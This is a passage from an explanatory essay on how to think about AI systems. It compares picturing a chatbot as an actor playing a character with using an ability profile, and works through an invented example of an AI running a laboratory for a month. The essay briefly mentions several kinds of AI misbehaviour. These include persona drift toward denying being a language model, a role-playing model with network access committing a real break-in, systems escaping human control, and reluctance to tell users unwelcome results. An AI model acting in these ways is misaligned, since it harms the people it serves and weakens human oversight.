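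Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about an AI's psychology in human terms. This differs from picturing a smarter human, because their advice concerns the temperament and values of the character the AI plays, not its skills. An actor can play a surgeon convincingly without being able to operate. Thinking of a chatbot as a character leads us to expect that it will keep up an expert's tone when its expertise runs out, as Fable did when it explained the rhythm of poems to Mollick. It helps much less in predicting where the expertise will run out.

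It is particularly good at explaining why a chatbot can seem to have several points of view. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity, which they call the Assistant Axis, that measures how closely the model keeps to its trained assistant character (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026). One of their examples, from Llama 3.3 70B in a role-play, is "I am a large language model, but I'm also an engineer". When they pushed the model's activity further from the assistant character, it could deny being a language model at all. These are selected examples, but according to the newsletter article *Large language models can drift*, a model can also move away from its usual character without being pushed, during a long or emotional conversation. The researchers developed a way to push it back.

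Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a language model that control particular character traits. So part of a chatbot's personality can change while its knowledge stays the same, which is hard to imagine in a person.

The different characters still have a lot in common. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compared the Assistant with other characters by breaking the network's activity into many separate features, some of which people can recognise. The four characters that the model role-played kept a substantial core of the Assistant, including features linked to offering help and reassurance. Characters in stories that the model wrote lacked those behavioural features. So when a user asks a chatbot to play a pirate, the result may be closer to the Assistant acting as a pirate than to a separate character.

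*ANIMASK* (2026) found a similar pattern in what characters do. It had six models from different companies make the characters' choices in 40 stories, then compared the outcomes with how each story had originally continued. The characters stayed in role very well, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. Yet the stories tended to end in the same standstill, where the characters kept their goals, avoided any move they couldn't take back, and waited. Under five of the six models, a character whose personality called for crossing a line acted in keeping with that personality at about four in five of the relevant points, so the models weren't simply ignoring their instructions. Fiction may be a poor guide to real work, but a model asked to act as a bold manager may talk boldly and put off every final decision.

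The actor picture allows for models to improve, but it might stop fitting them as they do. In its account of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic notes that characters come from the first stage of training, and that companies greatly expanded the later stages in 2025. It is an open question whether the additional training makes models less like characters, or gives them goals that belong to no character.

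A model's role play can have real consequences, so it is wrong to expect only pretence. A model that plays a hacker while it has access to a real network can commit a real break-in, unlike one that plays a burglar in conversation, where nobody loses anything.

### Using a profile instead

One can also do without a picture. This means listing the abilities a job needs, recording how the system compares with people on each, noting where it is strongest and weakest, and then reasoning about one task at a time.

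The first difficulty is choosing the list. Morris and colleagues describe three kinds. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, needs only ten or twenty entries, but psychologists drew it up for people, so it may leave out abilities that only machines have. A list of practical skills is easier to apply to a job, but it can get very long. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The third kind records what people use AI for, which is useful to governments but always lags behind what the newest systems can do.

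Morris and colleagues also explain why people need to know both a system's floor and its peaks. Anyone who looks only at the peaks will overestimate the floor and trust the system with too much, while anyone who tracks only the floor will be surprised when one ability shoots up. Either mistake can be dangerous. A system that is superb at science but has poor common sense might cause an accident while pursuing a narrow goal. But a complex plan usually requires many abilities at once, so a very uneven system may be unable to carry one out unless people fill the gaps. Morris and colleagues think this arguably lowers the risk of such a system escaping human control.

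### A laboratory for a month

Suppose a small laboratory is looking for an enzyme that works in cold water, and puts an AI system in charge for a month. The system reads the literature, chooses the experiments, programs the instruments and tells two technicians what to do. It also interprets the results and decides when to give up on an approach. The laboratory and its numbers are invented, but the expectations in the last column are based on weaknesses that current systems have shown elsewhere.

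| Task | Smarter-human picture | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Read 500 papers and propose experiments | Excellent | Excellent, since this is a known peak |
| Program the instruments | Excellent | Excellent for common software, doubtful for the laboratory's own |
| Read a dial in a photograph | Trivial | Frequent errors unless tests show otherwise |
| Remember which sample is in which freezer | Trivial | Unreliable from memory, good with a database |
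| Drop an approach that isn't working | Better than any human director | Uncertain, with a risk of endless extra analyses |
| Learn how this laboratory works | Like a new colleague, only faster | Limited to what gets into its notes |

An owner who pictures the system as a smarter human will imagine a brilliant scientist who never sleeps. Ordinary scientists can run a laboratory for months, so the owner will expect the system to do so easily. The owner will also assume that a system able to design a clever experiment will notice when two tubes have the same label. Believing that only its most difficult reasoning needs checking, the owner will meet with it once a week to discuss its conclusions.

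Somebody who uses a profile will agree about the reading and the design of experiments, but will want to check other things. Suppose the laboratory does 200 runs in the month. The system makes an error in the design of 2 per cent of them, misreads the dial in 20 per cent and makes an error of analysis in 3 per cent, all independently. The share of good runs is then

$$0.98 \times 0.80 \times 0.97 \approx 76\%$$

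or about 152 runs. The owner has time to check one step in every run, and catches every error there. If she checks the analysis, as she would with a human scientist, she ends up with about 157 good runs. If she checks the dial, she ends up with about 190. Better still, she could buy a digital gauge and spend her time on the analysis after all.

Some mistakes would be harder to foresee. In his talk, Karpathy describes an agent that wrote code for an app to match customers' payments to their accounts by email address. People may pay with one address and log in with another, so he had to insist on a permanent number for each user. Similarly, an agent might match samples to results by the name on the tube, using code that looks sensible and works until two tubes have the same name. With a profile, one would at least know to check how the system identifies samples, because agents have made this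 kind of mistake before.

The two approaches also differ over how performance changes over the month. A human director would probably get better at the job as she learned that one centrifuge runs hot and which supplier is always late. A system that depends on notes may gain much less from the experience. A month of full-time work is also about 160 hours, far longer than nearly all of METR's tasks, so the profile has little data on work of this length. Good results in the system's first week would therefore be weaker evidence about its fourth week than they would be for a person.

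The owner can find out which approach is more accurate by including some very easy tasks in the first week, such as reading ten dials and finding ten samples. If the system does them all perfectly, she can relax a little. A future system might have no gaps on any of the tasks, and then the two approaches would lead to the same predictions about its abilities.

### What a profile costs

A profile is much harder to imagine than a person. Most people can guess what a brilliant scientist would do on finding a broken freezer, but it is much harder to guess from a list of 20 scores what an AI system would do. People in a hurry will probably forget the scores and go back to imagining the scientist.

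A profile also gives little information about abilities that nobody has tested. The car-wash question, for example, tests something nobody would have thought to list as a skill. Testing each ability separately can miss failures that appear only when a job needs several at once. And because a profile records only what a system can do, the actor picture is more useful for understanding what the system will do when it is free to choose.

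When there is no test result, the training pressures that Karpathy describes are a reasonable starting point for a guess. They suggest first testing things that people seldom write down, that a computer can't easily mark, or that users would rather not hear. In the laboratory, the owner might check whether the system will tell her that her favourite enzyme doesn't work.
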